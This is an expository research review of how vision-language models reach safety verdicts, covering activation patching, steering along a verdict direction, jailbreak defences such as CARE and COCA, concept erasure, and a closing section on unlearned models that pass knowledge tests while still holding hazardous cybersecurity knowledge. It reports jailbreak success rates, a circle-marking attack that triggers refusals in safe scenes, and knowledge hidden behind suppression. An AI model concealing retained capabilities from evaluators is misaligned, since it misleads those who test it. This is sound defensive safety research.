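Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B were each instructed to act as a safety classifier, answering "Yes" if the combination was safe and "No" if it was unsafe. They answered the perception question correctly for both images in 48 to 51 of the 60 pairs, but gave the right safety verdict for both images in only 28, 15 and 23 pairs, respectively. Across the three models, an unsafe image was judged safe in 78 cases. In 61 of these, the model answered the perception question about that image correctly. In 54 of those 61, it also correctly answered "No" to the perception question about the safe image, so it was not simply answering "Yes" every time.

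*SafeGesture* (2026), which tests models on what hand gestures mean in different situations, found a similar gap. GPT-4o recognized the gesture 98.4% of the time but was only 53.3% accurate on safety.

However, the perception question names the hazard. A correct answer shows that the model can find a crack when asked about one, but it might still fail to register the crack when asked only whether a request is safe. Hidden states can help determine whether it registers the crack in that case.

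### Tracing the verdict by activation patching

*Activation patching* copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues ran the model on the unsafe input, replaced the state at a chosen layer and position with the state from the safe input, and let the later layers continue from there. The measure is

recovery = (P_patched − P_unsafe) / (P_safe − P_unsafe)

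where each P is the probability the model gives to "safe". If the probability is 0.1 for the unsafe input, 0.9 for the safe input and 0.7 after patching, the recovery is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. A recovery of 0 means that the copied state made no difference, and 1 means that it restored the safe verdict completely.

The researchers patched only pairs that the models had judged correctly, 160 in all. The verdict moved through three places:

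- *The evidence.* In the earliest layers, copying the changed word alone restored the verdict almost completely. Copying the changed image region gave an average recovery of 0.34 to 0.57 across the layers before the verdict reached the final token. The same number of random visual tokens gave at most 0.02.
- *The text after the evidence.* In the middle layers, the rest of the request and the formatting tokens carried the verdict, with peak recoveries of 0.52 to 0.94. In an image pair this text is identical in both inputs, so its hidden states can differ only because of what they take in from the image.
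- *The final token.* Copying the state at the last position did almost nothing in the earlier layers (0.01 to 0.03) and then restored nearly the whole verdict (0.91 to 0.96).

At the model's last layer, recovery at the final token has to be 1, because the model computes its answer from that state. The informative result is where the jump occurs. The researchers call the first layer with an average recovery above 0.5 the *handoff layer*. They also found it for two newer models and for the chat part of MSSBench, where the two images are different photographs:

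| Model | Number of layers | Text pairs | Image pairs | MSSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 45 | 44 | 44 |
| InternVL3-8B | 28 | 19 | 18 | 18 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 26 | 26 | 25 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 30 | 17 | 19 | 16 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 52 | 28 | 29 | 28 |

The effects of changing a word and changing an image region thus reach the final token at nearly the same depth. The handoff for the perception question also happens around that depth, at layers 44, 20 and 26 in the first three models, so the route isn't specific to safety.

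Earlier causal tracing usually added random noise to the input instead of using a second input. Noise worked poorly here, changing the verdict in only 28 of the 66 correctly judged image pairs.

### Blocking the route with attention knockout

Patching locates the verdict but doesn't show how it gets from one place to the next. *Attention knockout* tests this by preventing chosen positions from attending to others in a block of neighbouring layers. If z is the verdict score ("Yes" minus "No"), the measure is the share of the gap between the two inputs that remains:

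remaining gap = (z_safe − z_unsafe, with the block) / (z_safe − z_unsafe, without it)

When the researchers stopped the final token from attending to the changed word or to the image, at least 92% of the gap remained, even when they blocked the connection in every layer. The final token therefore doesn't need direct access to the evidence. Stopping the text after the image from attending to the image left 24% to 56% of the gap, and stopping the final token from attending to that text left 32% to 73%. For a photograph of a red light, information about the light's colour first passes to the tokens of "Can I cross the light now?", and the final token then gets the result from those tokens.

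*Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) describes much the same route for ordinary questions about images. There, information passes from the image to the question in the lower and middle layers, first from the whole image and then mainly from the relevant patches.

At the end of this route, much of the gap depends on a fairly small set of attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues used half of the text pairs to identify the 20 most influential heads. Blocking those heads on the other half removed 33% to 59% of the gap, while blocking 20 random heads removed 2% to 9%. Of the top 20 heads for text pairs, 12 to 16 were also in the top 20 for image pairs.

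### One direction for text and image evidence

At the handoff layer, the researchers computed a *verdict direction*, the average difference between the final-token states of the safe and unsafe inputs:

Δ = mean(h_safe − h_unsafe)

They always left out the pair they were testing. This is the usual difference of means, but minimal pairs remove many of the incidental differences that can distort it.

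Adding Δ to the final token of an unsafe input changed the verdict to safe, with a peak recovery of at least 1.0. Random directions of the same length recovered at most 5%. A direction computed only from image pairs also worked on text pairs, and vice versa. The image and text directions had a cosine similarity of 0.92 in all three models, while directions from two random halves of the same kind of pair had similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. The image and text directions are therefore about as similar as such small samples allow.

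To test whether the models' verdicts depend on the direction Δ, the researchers removed it from five layers around the handoff, at every position from the evidence onwards. This left at most 28% of the verdict gap. Removing random directions left 92% to 101% on average, and removing the direction along which the output layer separates "Yes" from "No" left 98% to 100%. When the researchers also removed Δ from all later layers, both inputs of a pair received the same verdict. In Qwen2.5-VL, that verdict was "unsafe" for the text pairs and "safe" for the image pairs, so removing Δ did not make the model reliably more or less cautious.

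This effect is much larger than in *Compositional Unalignment*, where removing a difference of means did little more than removing random directions. That study scored written answers from a fine-tuned model, and its dangerous and harmless inputs were less closely matched. Either difference could explain the conflicting results, and nobody seems to have run both tests on the same model and data.

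To further check that Δ isn't just a preference for one word, the researchers swapped the answer words, so that "Yes" meant unsafe, and added the original Δ at the handoff layer. The verdict still moved towards safe, now expressed as "No", in all 65 pairs for Qwen2.5-VL and in 45 of 47 for Gemma-3. InternVL3 could not follow the swapped instruction well enough to be tested.

The swap also suggests that Δ isn't purely about safety. Its effect was only 28% to 58% as large as before, and the directions computed under the two instructions had cosine similarities of 0.67 to 0.80. As a simple model, suppose that Δ = s + a, where s stands for safety, a stands for the answer word, and the two are perpendicular. Swapping the words gives s − a, and the similarity is

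(‖s‖² − ‖a‖²) / (‖s‖² + ‖a‖²)

A similarity of 0.80 would mean that the answer word accounts for a tenth of the squared length of Δ, and 0.67 would mean about a sixth. Two to four layers after the handoff, adding Δ moved the model towards the word "Yes" instead, so applying the same method slightly too late would steer the wording of the answer.

Δ tracks the models' verdicts rather than whether a scene is really dangerous. Used as a classifier, it predicted those verdicts almost perfectly, including the mistaken ones, and it predicted the true labels no better than the verdicts did.

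Without any new data, adding the direction also changed verdicts on MSSBench from the handoff layer onward, with peak recoveries of 1.01 to 1.14. The image-size flaw that Barrios and Barrios found in MSSBench cannot have shaped this direction, because the two images in each SSU-Bench pair are the same size. The handoff layers and the direction's effects also replicated on 46 text pairs that the researchers wrote after finalizing their analyses.

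### Steering free-form answers

Most of these experiments measure a one-word verdict, so Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues also tested whether the direction matters in ordinary chat. They dropped the safety instruction, let the models answer the requests from the image pairs, and subtracted twice the text-pair direction at every position after the image. The share of answers that warned of a risk rose from 44% to 63% in Qwen2.5-VL, from 42% to 60% in InternVL3 and from 53% to 82% in Gemma-3. With random directions, the share was 46% to 48%. At least 92% of the steered answers were coherent.

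Some of the new warnings identified the right hazard. When Qwen2.5-VL was asked about using a photograph as the cover of a camera listing, its response without steering described the photograph as an excellent choice. The steered response warned that the picture included an identity card.

However, half of the 120 answers were about safe images, and the published percentages combine both halves, so readers can't tell whether the models became better at recognizing danger or just warned more often. The warning counts also depend on an automatic judge, which agreed with one of the researchers on 82 of 100 answers.

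### Whether one direction is enough

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a conclusion in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* that seems to conflict with a single shared direction. They searched ten VLMs for individual neurons that cause refusals. They set each candidate neuron to its average value on safe requests, measured how much less likely a refusal became, and compared the effect with those of 300 control neurons. They repeated the search after disabling the neurons already found, because other neurons can take over their role.

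For harmful text, the researchers found 48 to 130 neurons per model, and disabling them lowered refusals of direct harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average. For harmful images, they found at most nine, and disabling those had no consistent effect on new data. They conclude that text safety occupies about five directions, while visual safety needs at least 50.

Their own controls weaken that last claim. In Qwen2.5-VL, removing the single best visual direction lowered refusals by 30 points, compared with 5 for a random direction. Removing 50 directions lowered refusals by 53 points, compared with 25 for 50 random ones. The effect beyond chance was 25 points with one direction and 28 with fifty. On the text side, removing five directions lowered refusals by only 5 points, which provides little evidence about how many directions text safety needs.

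The neuron results also suggest that a harmful image can trigger refusal through some of the same neurons as harmful text. When a harmful image came with a neutral request to list the steps of the activity it showed, disabling the *text* neurons lowered refusals by about 20 points. Li and colleagues may well be right that models detect visual harm in many different ways, since a cracked helmet and a red light look nothing alike. The SSU-Bench results concern a later stage, after the model has combined the picture with the request.

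### Where detected hazards are lost

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues next examined 59 cases in which a model judged both images of a pair safe, although it correctly answered the perception question about the unsafe image. At each place along the route, they measured how far the hazard moved the hidden states and compared this with pairs the model judged correctly.

In the edited region, the hazard moved the states as far as in the correctly judged pairs, but in the text after the image it moved them only 9% to 20% as far. When the researchers asked the perception question about the same images, the shift in that text was 75% to 85% of normal. By the final token, the hazard had moved the state only 13% to 24% of the normal distance along Δ. So the image tokens contained the evidence even under the safety instruction, but little of it reached the request.

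Attention from the request's tokens to the edited region was also lower in the missed cases. In two of the models, it was lower for the safe image too, which suggests that the scene and the request determine where the model's attention goes, whether or not a hazard is present.

*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) reports a related failure in a model that drives a car. The model's representation contains recoverable evidence of an obstacle, but this evidence influences the planned speed much less than the car's own recent motion does.

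### An attention fix and its rivals

If the evidence fails to reach the request, strengthening that connection should help. To find which visual tokens to strengthen without knowing where the hazard is, the researchers gave each token v a score:

s_v = Σ (W_O · W_V · x_v) · d

Here x_v is the token's input to a layer's attention step, and the matrices W_V and W_O turn it into the vector that attention would add to the request's hidden state if all the attention weight were on that token. The unit vector d points from safe to unsafe in the text after the image. The score sums these contributions over the layers up to about the handoff, so a high score means attending to the token would push the request towards "unsafe".

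The fix multiplies by 32 the attention weights from the request to the top 10% of visual tokens, before the model rescales the weights to sum to 1. If 100 visual tokens had equal weights and nothing else received attention, the ten boosted tokens' share of attention would rise from 10% to 320 / 410, or 78%.

The researchers chose the settings on one half of the image pairs and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The results for the three models together were:

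| Method | Pairs judged correctly, of 180 | Missed hazards recovered, of 59 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 66 | – |
| Attention fix | 93 | 32 |
| Stricter threshold for "safe" | 78 | 18 |
| More attention to all visual tokens | 77 | 12 |
| More attention to random visual tokens | 74 | 14 |
| Steering along Δ | 66 | 14 |

Steering recovered some hazards but did not change the number of correctly judged pairs. A fixed vector shifts safe and unsafe inputs alike, so its effect is much like that of a stricter threshold. Suppose the score z is 4 for a safe image and 3 for the matching unsafe one, because the model has lost most of the information about the hazard. Subtracting 3.5 from every score gives the two images different verdicts, but it also falsely flags every other safe image that scored below 3.5. The attention fix can widen the gap between the two images because it acts before that information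 is lost. The same boost in later layers recovered only one of the 59 hazards.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to steering, because it used one steering strength for three models that make different kinds of mistakes. But the fix also used one setting for all three, and it recovered 18 of 28 hazards in InternVL3 but only 7 of 19 in Qwen2.5-VL. It caused 15 new false alarms among 142 safe images, compared with 12 for the stricter threshold.

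Applied to MSSBench without adjustment, the fix raised the number of correctly judged pairs, out of 600, from 107 to 137 in Qwen2.5-VL, from 72 to 187 in InternVL3 and from 191 to 290 in Gemma-3. More than half of the pairs were still wrong in every model. The fix requires access to a model's attention weights, so it works only on open-weight models or for developers working on their own models. SSU-Bench has only 117 pairs, the edited images are synthetic, and nearly all the measurements cover yes-or-no verdicts given under a safety instruction. The experiments included no jailbreaks, so they don't show whether an attacker could keep the evidence from reaching the request.

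### Safety judgements that follow visual cues

A person can also direct a model's attention by drawing marks on the image. *SAVeS* (Hinojosa, Grange and Ghanem, 2026) calls this "semantic steering", although it changes the input rather than editing the hidden states. The paper tests it on 67 pairs of robot scenes from MSSBench and 60 new pairs. In each pair, the same instruction is safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. For example, putting the items on a counter into a jar is harmless if they are sweets, but not if they are detergent pods and the jar is for children.

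Their scoring separates caution from understanding. It counts how often a model refuses or warns in an unsafe scene, how often it names the actual hazard, and how often it refuses or warns in a safe scene. For Qwen3-VL-8B on the MSSBench scenes, the percentages were:

| Image given to the model | Unsafe scene, refused or warned | Unsafe scene, right hazard named | Safe scene, refused or warned |
|---|---|---|---|
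| Original | 34.3 | 10.4 | 14.9 |
| Original and a close-up of the object | 64.2 | 35.8 | 20.9 |
| Red circles on the relevant objects | 73.1 | 28.4 | 38.8 |
| White circles on the same objects | 41.8 | 19.4 | 14.9 |
| White circle on the relevant object, red on others | 83.6 | 0.0 | 80.6 |

The last row shows the results of an attack. The model refused or warned in most of the unsafe scenes, but it never named the real danger and was almost as likely to refuse in a safe scene. A sticker with the word "DANGER" had a similar effect on Qwen3-VL-32B, which then refused or warned in 91.7% of the safe scenes in the researchers' own set.

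The prompt's wording also contributed. The red circles came with a prompt to focus on red circles, and when the prompt didn't mention the colour, the rate in unsafe scenes fell from 73.1% to 46.3%, close to the rate for white circles.

Hinojosa and colleagues conclude that models rely on learned associations rather than a grounded understanding of the scene. The attack supports this, but other results suggest that models use both. Circling the right objects and prompting GPT-5 to look at them raised the share of hazards it named correctly from 44.8% to 70.1%. A close-up more than tripled that share for Qwen3-VL-8B. Both results fit the SSU-Bench findings that models often detect a hazard without using that information, and that directing their attention to the hazard helps.

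Measuring the verdict direction under such an attack would connect the two studies. If a red circle on a harmless object moves the final token's representation as far along Δ as a real hazard does, the direction represents the model's assessment of danger, whatever caused it, and steering along it would be subject to the same errors.

### Disabling layers to find unsafe channels

Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models via Causal Discovery*, disabled whole layers to find which parts of a model matter for jailbreaks. Attacks succeeded more often when layers 12 to 14 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B or layers 16 to 18 of LLaVA-OneVision were disabled. Within these layers, bypassing the MLP raised the attack success rate more than making the attention uniform did.

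If disabling a layer makes attacks more successful, the layer must normally help the model to refuse, although the paper describes these layers as pathways for unsafe behaviour. Disabling a layer also locates a verdict less precisely than patching, because it disrupts everything the layer does. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the handoff found with SSU-Bench comes at layer 20 of 28, well after layers 12 to 14. Both results could be correct if the earlier layers prepare information that the verdict later depends on.

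The repair, called CARE, removes many directions at once from the MLP outputs in the chosen layers. Let C_m and C_b be the covariance matrices of the hidden states for malicious and benign inputs, which describe how widely the states vary in each direction. CARE looks for directions u that make this ratio large:

(uᵀ C_m u) / (uᵀ C_b u)

Suppose malicious states have variances of 4 and 9 along two axes, and benign states have variances of 4 and 1. The malicious-to-benign ratios are 1 and 9, so CARE would remove the second axis. It selects the 256 directions with the largest ratios, computes separate sets of directions for visual and text tokens, and blends the two corrections.

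Like standard PCA, CARE first subtracts averages, but it uses each group's own average, so it can miss the kind of direction that a difference of means finds. The removal formula as printed is also not a true projection, because the method scales each direction by its benign variance. It would remove only a quarter of the component along a direction with a benign variance of 4, and would subtract four times the component if the variance were 0.25.

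CARE still lowered Qwen2.5-VL's attack success rate from 20.00% to 6.55% on JailBreakV and from 36.29% to 8.72% on MM-SafetyBench, where ASTRA reached 15.57%. Random directions gave 22.30% and 36.10% on the same two benchmarks, so the choice of directions matters. Against pictures with altered pixels, leaving out the visual set raised the rate from 4.60% to 46.13%, while leaving out the text set raised it to 15.51%. The examples used to find the directions included JailBreakV pictures, adversarial pictures and pictures of written instructions, so these tests mostly involved kinds of attack already in those examples. Qwen's score on MM-Vet, a test of combined visual skills, fell by 5.73%.

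Fu and colleagues also applied CARE at other depths to check that they had found the right layers. In LLaVA-OneVision, the average attack success rate was 21.7% with the middle layers, 26.8% with the early layers and 23.8% with the late layers. In Qwen2.5-VL, the rates were closer, at 11.5% for the middle layers, 12.1% for the early and 13.8% for the late, so the choice of layers seems to matter little in that model.

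## Can harmfulness be erased from a model's representations?

CARE removes hundreds of directions and makes jailbreaks succeed less often, but that doesn't show that the information in those directions is gone. The model may also hold it along other directions, or in a combination of several. Research on *concept erasure* studies this more directly. It aims to edit a set of vectors so that nobody can predict a chosen label, such as "harmful", from them, while changing the vectors as little as possible.

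### What linear erasure guarantees

The simplest predictor to defend against is a linear one, which gives a hidden state x the score w · x + b. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved exactly when such predictors fail. For inputs labeled harmful or harmless, these conditions are equivalent:

- No linear predictor does better than one that ignores x and gives every input the same score.
- The mean hidden state is the same for harmful and harmless inputs.
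- Every coordinate of x has zero covariance with the label.

Here "better" means a lower average loss, for any convex loss function. That includes the cross-entropy used to train most classifiers.

If both groups have the same mean state, a linear predictor is useless for telling them apart. Its average score over a group equals its score for the group's mean state, so both groups get the same average score. With a convex loss, the average loss over each group can't be lower than the loss at that average score, so a predictor that gives every input that score does at least as well.

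An eraser therefore only needs to make the two means equal. Projecting out the difference of means does this, but usually changes the hidden states more than necessary. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, finds the edit with the smallest average squared change among all linear maps with an added constant. It rescales the space so that the states vary equally in every direction, projects out the difference of means there, and then reverses the rescaling. With only two labels, the formula simplifies to

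r(x) = x − a · δ, where a = δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

Here δ is the difference between the two means, μ is the overall mean, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the states. LEACE subtracts a multiple of the difference of means and uses the covariance to determine how much to subtract.

Suppose the harmful states are (2, 1) and (0, −1), and the harmless ones are (0, 1) and (−2, −1). The means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so δ = (2, 0). Ordinary removal sets the first coordinate to zero, which moves the states by an average squared distance of 2. LEACE changes (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂), which moves them by an average of only 1. Both groups end up at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so their means are equal. LEACE changes the states less because it keeps the part of the first coordinate that varies with the second in both groups.

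Belrose and colleagues tried this on vectors that BERT, an older text-only language model, produced for short biographies. After the edit, linear classifiers could predict a person's gender no better than chance. Accuracy at predicting profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

The guarantee is limited even for linear scores. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank inputs usefully when harmful and harmless inputs have equal means. For example, suppose harmful inputs score 1, 1 and −2, and harmless inputs always score 0. Both groups average 0, yet flagging every score above 0.5 catches two thirds of the harmful inputs with no false alarms. A method that steers whenever a score passes a threshold could therefore still work on linearly erased states.

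### Danger that depends on a combination

Zero covariance is also much weaker than *independence*, which would mean the edited state carries no information about the label. The difference matters most when danger comes from a combination.

As an invented example, suppose a photograph shows one of two medicines, and the user mentions one of two illnesses. Each medicine treats one illness and makes the other worse. Let x₁ be 1 or −1 depending on the medicine and x₂ be 1 or −1 depending on the illness, with all four combinations equally common. The label is the product x₁x₂, which is 1 when the medicine is safe and −1 when it is dangerous:

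| Medicine x₁ | Illness x₂ | Label x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 (safe) |
| −1 | −1 | 1 (safe) |
| 1 | −1 | −1 (dangerous) |
| −1 | 1 | −1 (dangerous) |

The safe states (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have mean (0, 0), and so do the dangerous states. The covariance with the label is therefore zero, and linear erasure removes nothing, even though the product of the two coordinates determines the label exactly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that LEACE removes at most one direction for a two-valued label, and none when the covariance is zero.

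A neural network doesn't even need to multiply. Two units in a feed-forward layer are enough:

max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂)

This sum is 2 for the safe combinations and 0 for the dangerous ones. A linear eraser applied before this layer would remove nothing, and a linear predictor could then detect the danger from the layer's output.

VLM safety includes many such cases, so it matters which layer is edited. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found the verdict direction at the handoff layer, after the model has combined the image and the request. Earlier layers may not have such a direction.

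Because later layers can recompute an erased concept, Belrose and colleagues erase it at every layer in turn, which they call *concept scrubbing*. They compute an eraser for the first layer, apply it, run the next layer on the edited states, and compute a new eraser there. In the text-only model LLaMA 7B, scrubbing information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing random directions instead left the error at 0.69, so the model relies on part-of-speech information.

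An older erasure method, SAL, raised the error to 3.24 bits. The researchers attribute the extra error to SAL removing other useful information, which would make parts of speech seem more important than they are. Experiments that remove a "harmful" direction could have the same problem if they credit the whole change in behaviour to harmfulness.

Part of speech is also a very broad concept, and Belrose and colleagues ask for tests on narrower concepts. They also don't know whether a model trained with scrubbing in place would learn to encode the scrubbed concept nonlinearly.

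Complete erasure may not be the right goal for a safety method, because a model must still detect danger to refuse. "Erasing harmful concepts" therefore makes sense only if it means erasing something else, such as the content of a harmful answer or the knowledge behind it.

### Unfamiliar jailbreaks as a test of the concept

In *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) approach the question by testing how models behave. They first released the paper in May 2025 as *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, and ICML, a machine learning conference, accepted it for 2026. They reason that if an intervention has really found the harmful concepts, it should work both on harmful requests like those used to fit it and on unfamiliar jailbreaks. They tested only text-only models.

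The interventions include CAST, which adds a refusal vector when a prompt meets a condition, and three others.

*Representation fine-tuning (ReFT)* trains a small edit while the model's own weights stay fixed. In its usual form, the edit is

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The rows of R pick out a few directions in the hidden state. ReFT replaces the state's components along those directions, Rh, with trained values, Wh + b, and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. Training adjusts R, W and b until the model produces the desired answers, so nobody has to name a concept or compute a difference of means.

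*Localized fine-tuning (LoFiT)* finds a small set of attention heads that matter for the task, then trains one vector for each and adds it to that head's output. The added vectors are the same for every input, as in activation addition, but LoFiT learns both the vectors and the heads through training.

*Affine concept editing (ACE)* modifies ordinary removal so that the component along a direction ends at a reference level, such as the average for harmless inputs, instead of at zero. For a direction d of length 1 and a reference state h₀, the edit is

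h′ = h − (h · d)d + (h₀ · d)d + αd

In the first worked example of a direction, affine editing with α = 0 would change the component from 2.6 to 1.4, the average for inputs without the concept. A nonzero α moves the component above or below that average.

On LLaMA-3.1-8B, LoFiT let through 2.5% of familiar harmful requests but 44.9% of unfamiliar jailbreaks. CAST let through 40.5% of the jailbreaks. Affine editing let through only 9.3% of them, but the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell to 7.3%.

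LoFiT's result is good evidence that its trained vectors don't act on harmfulness in general, since plain harmful requests and jailbreaks are both harmful. The reason for the failure is less clear. The edit may have trained the model to respond to the wording of plain harmful requests, or the jailbreaks may have kept harmfulness from showing up in the hidden states, which would leave even a correctly targeted edit little to act on. Measuring how strongly the hidden states represent harmfulness under each jailbreak, before and after the edit, would help distinguish these explanations.

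Affine editing's low jailbreak rate doesn't make it the most faithful of these methods. A model that can no longer solve simple mathematics problems may also be unable to write a useful answer to a jailbreak, and a confused answer would count as safe. The model could also have scored poorly in mathematics because it refused to answer the problems, as happened with CAST in Sheng and colleagues' experiments.

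The choice of training examples could also explain some of the gap. AlphaSteer worked well against jailbreaks that were not in its training data, but that data included other kinds of jailbreaks. Generalizing to jailbreaks is harder for an intervention fitted only to plainly worded requests. The two sets of results use different attacks, so a direct comparison wouldn't be fair.

Among VLM methods, ASTRA was tested in a similar way. Its steering direction comes from photographs with altered pixels, and its protection carried over to generated pictures containing harmful phrases, well for MiniGPT-4 but poorly for Qwen2-VL.

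A VLM version of the test would fit several interventions to the same harmful requests and then change how the danger is presented, for example by moving it from the text to the picture or splitting it between the two. The medicine example suggests that split danger would be the hardest case for a linear method fitted only to danger in text.

### A theorem that claims too much

Yang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for these failures. They accept that linear methods can erase a linear concept with little distortion. For the general case, the 2025 version of the paper states, as an impossibility theorem, that any non-constant edit whose output is independent of the label distorts the hidden states more than replacing them all with a constant would. If this were true, the least distorting way to erase harmfulness completely would also remove all other information from the hidden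 states.

The medicine example disproves it. Consider the edit that keeps the medicine and sets the illness to zero:

r(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, 0)

The output is (1, 0) half the time and (−1, 0) half the time, whether the combination is safe or dangerous. This makes it independent of the label, so no predictor can do better than guessing. The squared distortion is x₂², which is always 1. The best constant output is the mean, (0, 0), which has a squared distortion of x₁² + x₂² = 2. The non-constant edit therefore erases the label perfectly with half the squared distortion.

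The proof wrongly treats the edited state as constant once the label is known. Independence requires only that the edited states have the same distribution under both labels, so they can still vary among inputs with the same label, as they do here.

The example is one of many. Whenever some part of the hidden state is independent of harmfulness, perhaps the language of the request, an edit can keep that part and replace everything else with its average. This distorts the states less than replacing them all with a constant. An edit can also move two separate groups to the same values. If harmless states are at 0 and 2 and harmful ones at 10 and 12, adding 5 to the first group and subtracting 5 from the second puts both at 5 and 7. The average squared change is 25, compared with 26 for replacing every state with the overall mean of 6.

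A weaker version of the theorem is true. If an edit uses only the hidden state's label, its output can be independent of the label only if the output is constant. This version applies only to edits that discard everything else in the hidden state.

There is also a real limit on how much information perfect erasure can keep. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves that if the edited state r(x) carries no information about the label y, then

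I(r(x); x) ≤ H(x | y)

The left side is the information that the edited state keeps about the original. The right side is the uncertainty about the original state that remains once the label is known. The medicine example has four equally likely states, or 2 bits of information. Knowing the label leaves two possible states, or 1 bit. Keeping x₁ preserves exactly 1 bit, so this edit reaches the limit.

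Perfect erasure therefore removes at least the information about the label itself, though the rest can sometimes be kept. An edit that keeps more than the limit leaks some information about the label. For example, an edit that kept 1.5 of the 2 bits would reveal at least 0.5 bits about whether the combination was dangerous.

The proof assumes that there are finitely many possible states and that no state occurs under both labels. The second assumption may fail for harmfulness, since the same request can be harmful from one user and harmless from another. The paper also cautions that, for some data, an edit that reaches the limit may not exist.

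Finding such an edit is a separate problem. The medicine example is easy because the whole rule is known, but nobody has a complete description of how a language model encodes danger. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that erasing a concept so that no nonlinear predictor can recover it, without damaging the rest of the representation, is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose. They point out that in the worst case the states could contain the label in encrypted form, and even finding it would take an impractical amount of computation. This is a more plausible reason for pessimism than the theorem, but it is only a conjecture, and it doesn't rule out erasing a particular concept from a particular model.

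The abstract of the ICML version of *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention* still describes erasure as infeasible "in the general non-linear setting". This is false as a claim about every non-constant edit, for the reason above, but it would be defensible if it meant only that no known method reliably finds a good edit for any nonlinear concept. The jailbreak results don't depend on the theorem.

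### Naming the danger before answering

The proposed remedy, Concept Concentration (COCA), changes the training data but keeps the intervention methods the same. The researchers rewrite the training answers to include explicit reasoning, in which the model first identifies any unsafe concepts in the request and then decides how to respond. For example, if a story hides a request for bomb-making instructions, the model would learn to write that the story asks how to make explosives and that this is dangerous before it declines.

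With this data, the share of unfamiliar jailbreaks that got past LoFiT on LLaMA-3.1-8B fell from 44.9% to 10.4%. According to the paper's abstract, the models also kept strong performance on mathematics and code. Affine editing reached a similar jailbreak rate, but it made the model much worse at mathematics.

Yang and colleagues argue that the reasoning helps because it simplifies the boundary between harmful and benign hidden states, so a linear intervention can separate them more easily. The medicine example shows how this could work. If the model computes the product x₁x₂ and stores it as a third coordinate, the means of the two groups become (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1). The means now differ along the third coordinate, so a linear method can detect the danger or act on it.

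Concentrating a concept in this way still doesn't allow complete erasure. LEACE would set the third coordinate to zero and leave x₁ and x₂ unchanged, so a later layer could compute the product again. Removal would change the model's behaviour only if later layers relied on the stored product instead of recomputing it.

A corollary in the 2025 version supports the explanation, but its derivation relies on two approximations. The first is a Taylor approximation, which replaces a complicated function with a simpler one that is accurate only near a chosen point. This can fail badly for nonlinear concepts. For example, the first-order approximation of x₁x₂ around (0, 0) is zero everywhere, so it misses the danger. The second approximation treats the hidden states as isotropic, meaning that they vary equally in all directions. Real states don't, and AlphaSteer relies on benign states varying very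 little in many directions. The corollary therefore gives a reason to expect some improvement, but it doesn't prove that COCA makes harmfulness linear.

Another, simpler explanation for the results is that COCA is better refusal training. Many jailbreaks disguise a request. When the model restates the request plainly, it puts the harmful words back into its own context. Its answer can then depend on those words, and its existing safety training already covers plain harmful requests. LoFiT's vectors would then only need to make the model write the analysis, not represent harmfulness.

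In one of the paper's ablations, the researchers replaced the concepts specific to each request with fixed, generic ones, and the method worked less well. This suggests that the gain doesn't come only from longer answers or from a habit of writing something cautious first. But the result fits both explanations, because a generic analysis would separate the hidden states less well and would also fail to reveal what a disguised request was asking for.

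Several experiments could distinguish between them. One could replace the model's written analysis with a false one, such as a statement that a harmful request contains no unsafe concepts. If the model then complies, the written analysis controls the answer. If it still refuses, the hidden states for the request itself must carry enough information about the danger. Another experiment could examine the hidden states at the end of the request, before the model writes anything. If COCA has reorganized how the model represents danger, harmful and harmless requests should already be easier to separate there, including requests in unfamiliar jailbreaks. Comparing COCA with ordinary fine-tuning on the same rewritten answers would show whether restricting the change to a few attention heads contributes anything.

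COCA's written analysis resembles a concept bottleneck made of words. A person can read the concepts the model named and could try correcting them. But as in PSA-VLM, the model still has access to the original request while it answers, so the answer need not follow from the named concepts.

With this method, a VLM must also notice a danger in the image before it can name it. Having the model write down what the picture contains might help with hazards that it can detect but overlooks when judging safety, though COCA's results on text don't establish that.

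### Hiding knowledge and removing it

Developers can also try to erase the knowledge that makes an answer harmful, such as how to break into a computer system. *Unlearning* methods train a model to lose this knowledge while keeping its other abilities. Here too, a model can pass a test of its behaviour while still having the knowledge.

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available language models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A Chinese news article, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives many of the study's figures.

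The usual test is WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 four-option multiple-choice questions. Some of the unlearned models scored close to 25%, which is what guessing would give. Shone and Dunlap also tested the models by removing the option letters and comparing the probabilities each model gave to the text of each answer. For 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

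They also looked for the mechanisms behind the low scores. In some models, cybersecurity text acts like a backdoor trigger and disrupts the computation that normally produces the answer. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test work this way. In other models, the correct answer seems to form in the middle layers, and the last layers then suppress it. Four methods that suppress the answer this way increased the activity of neurons that are active on all kinds of text, typically by a factor of 3 to 50.

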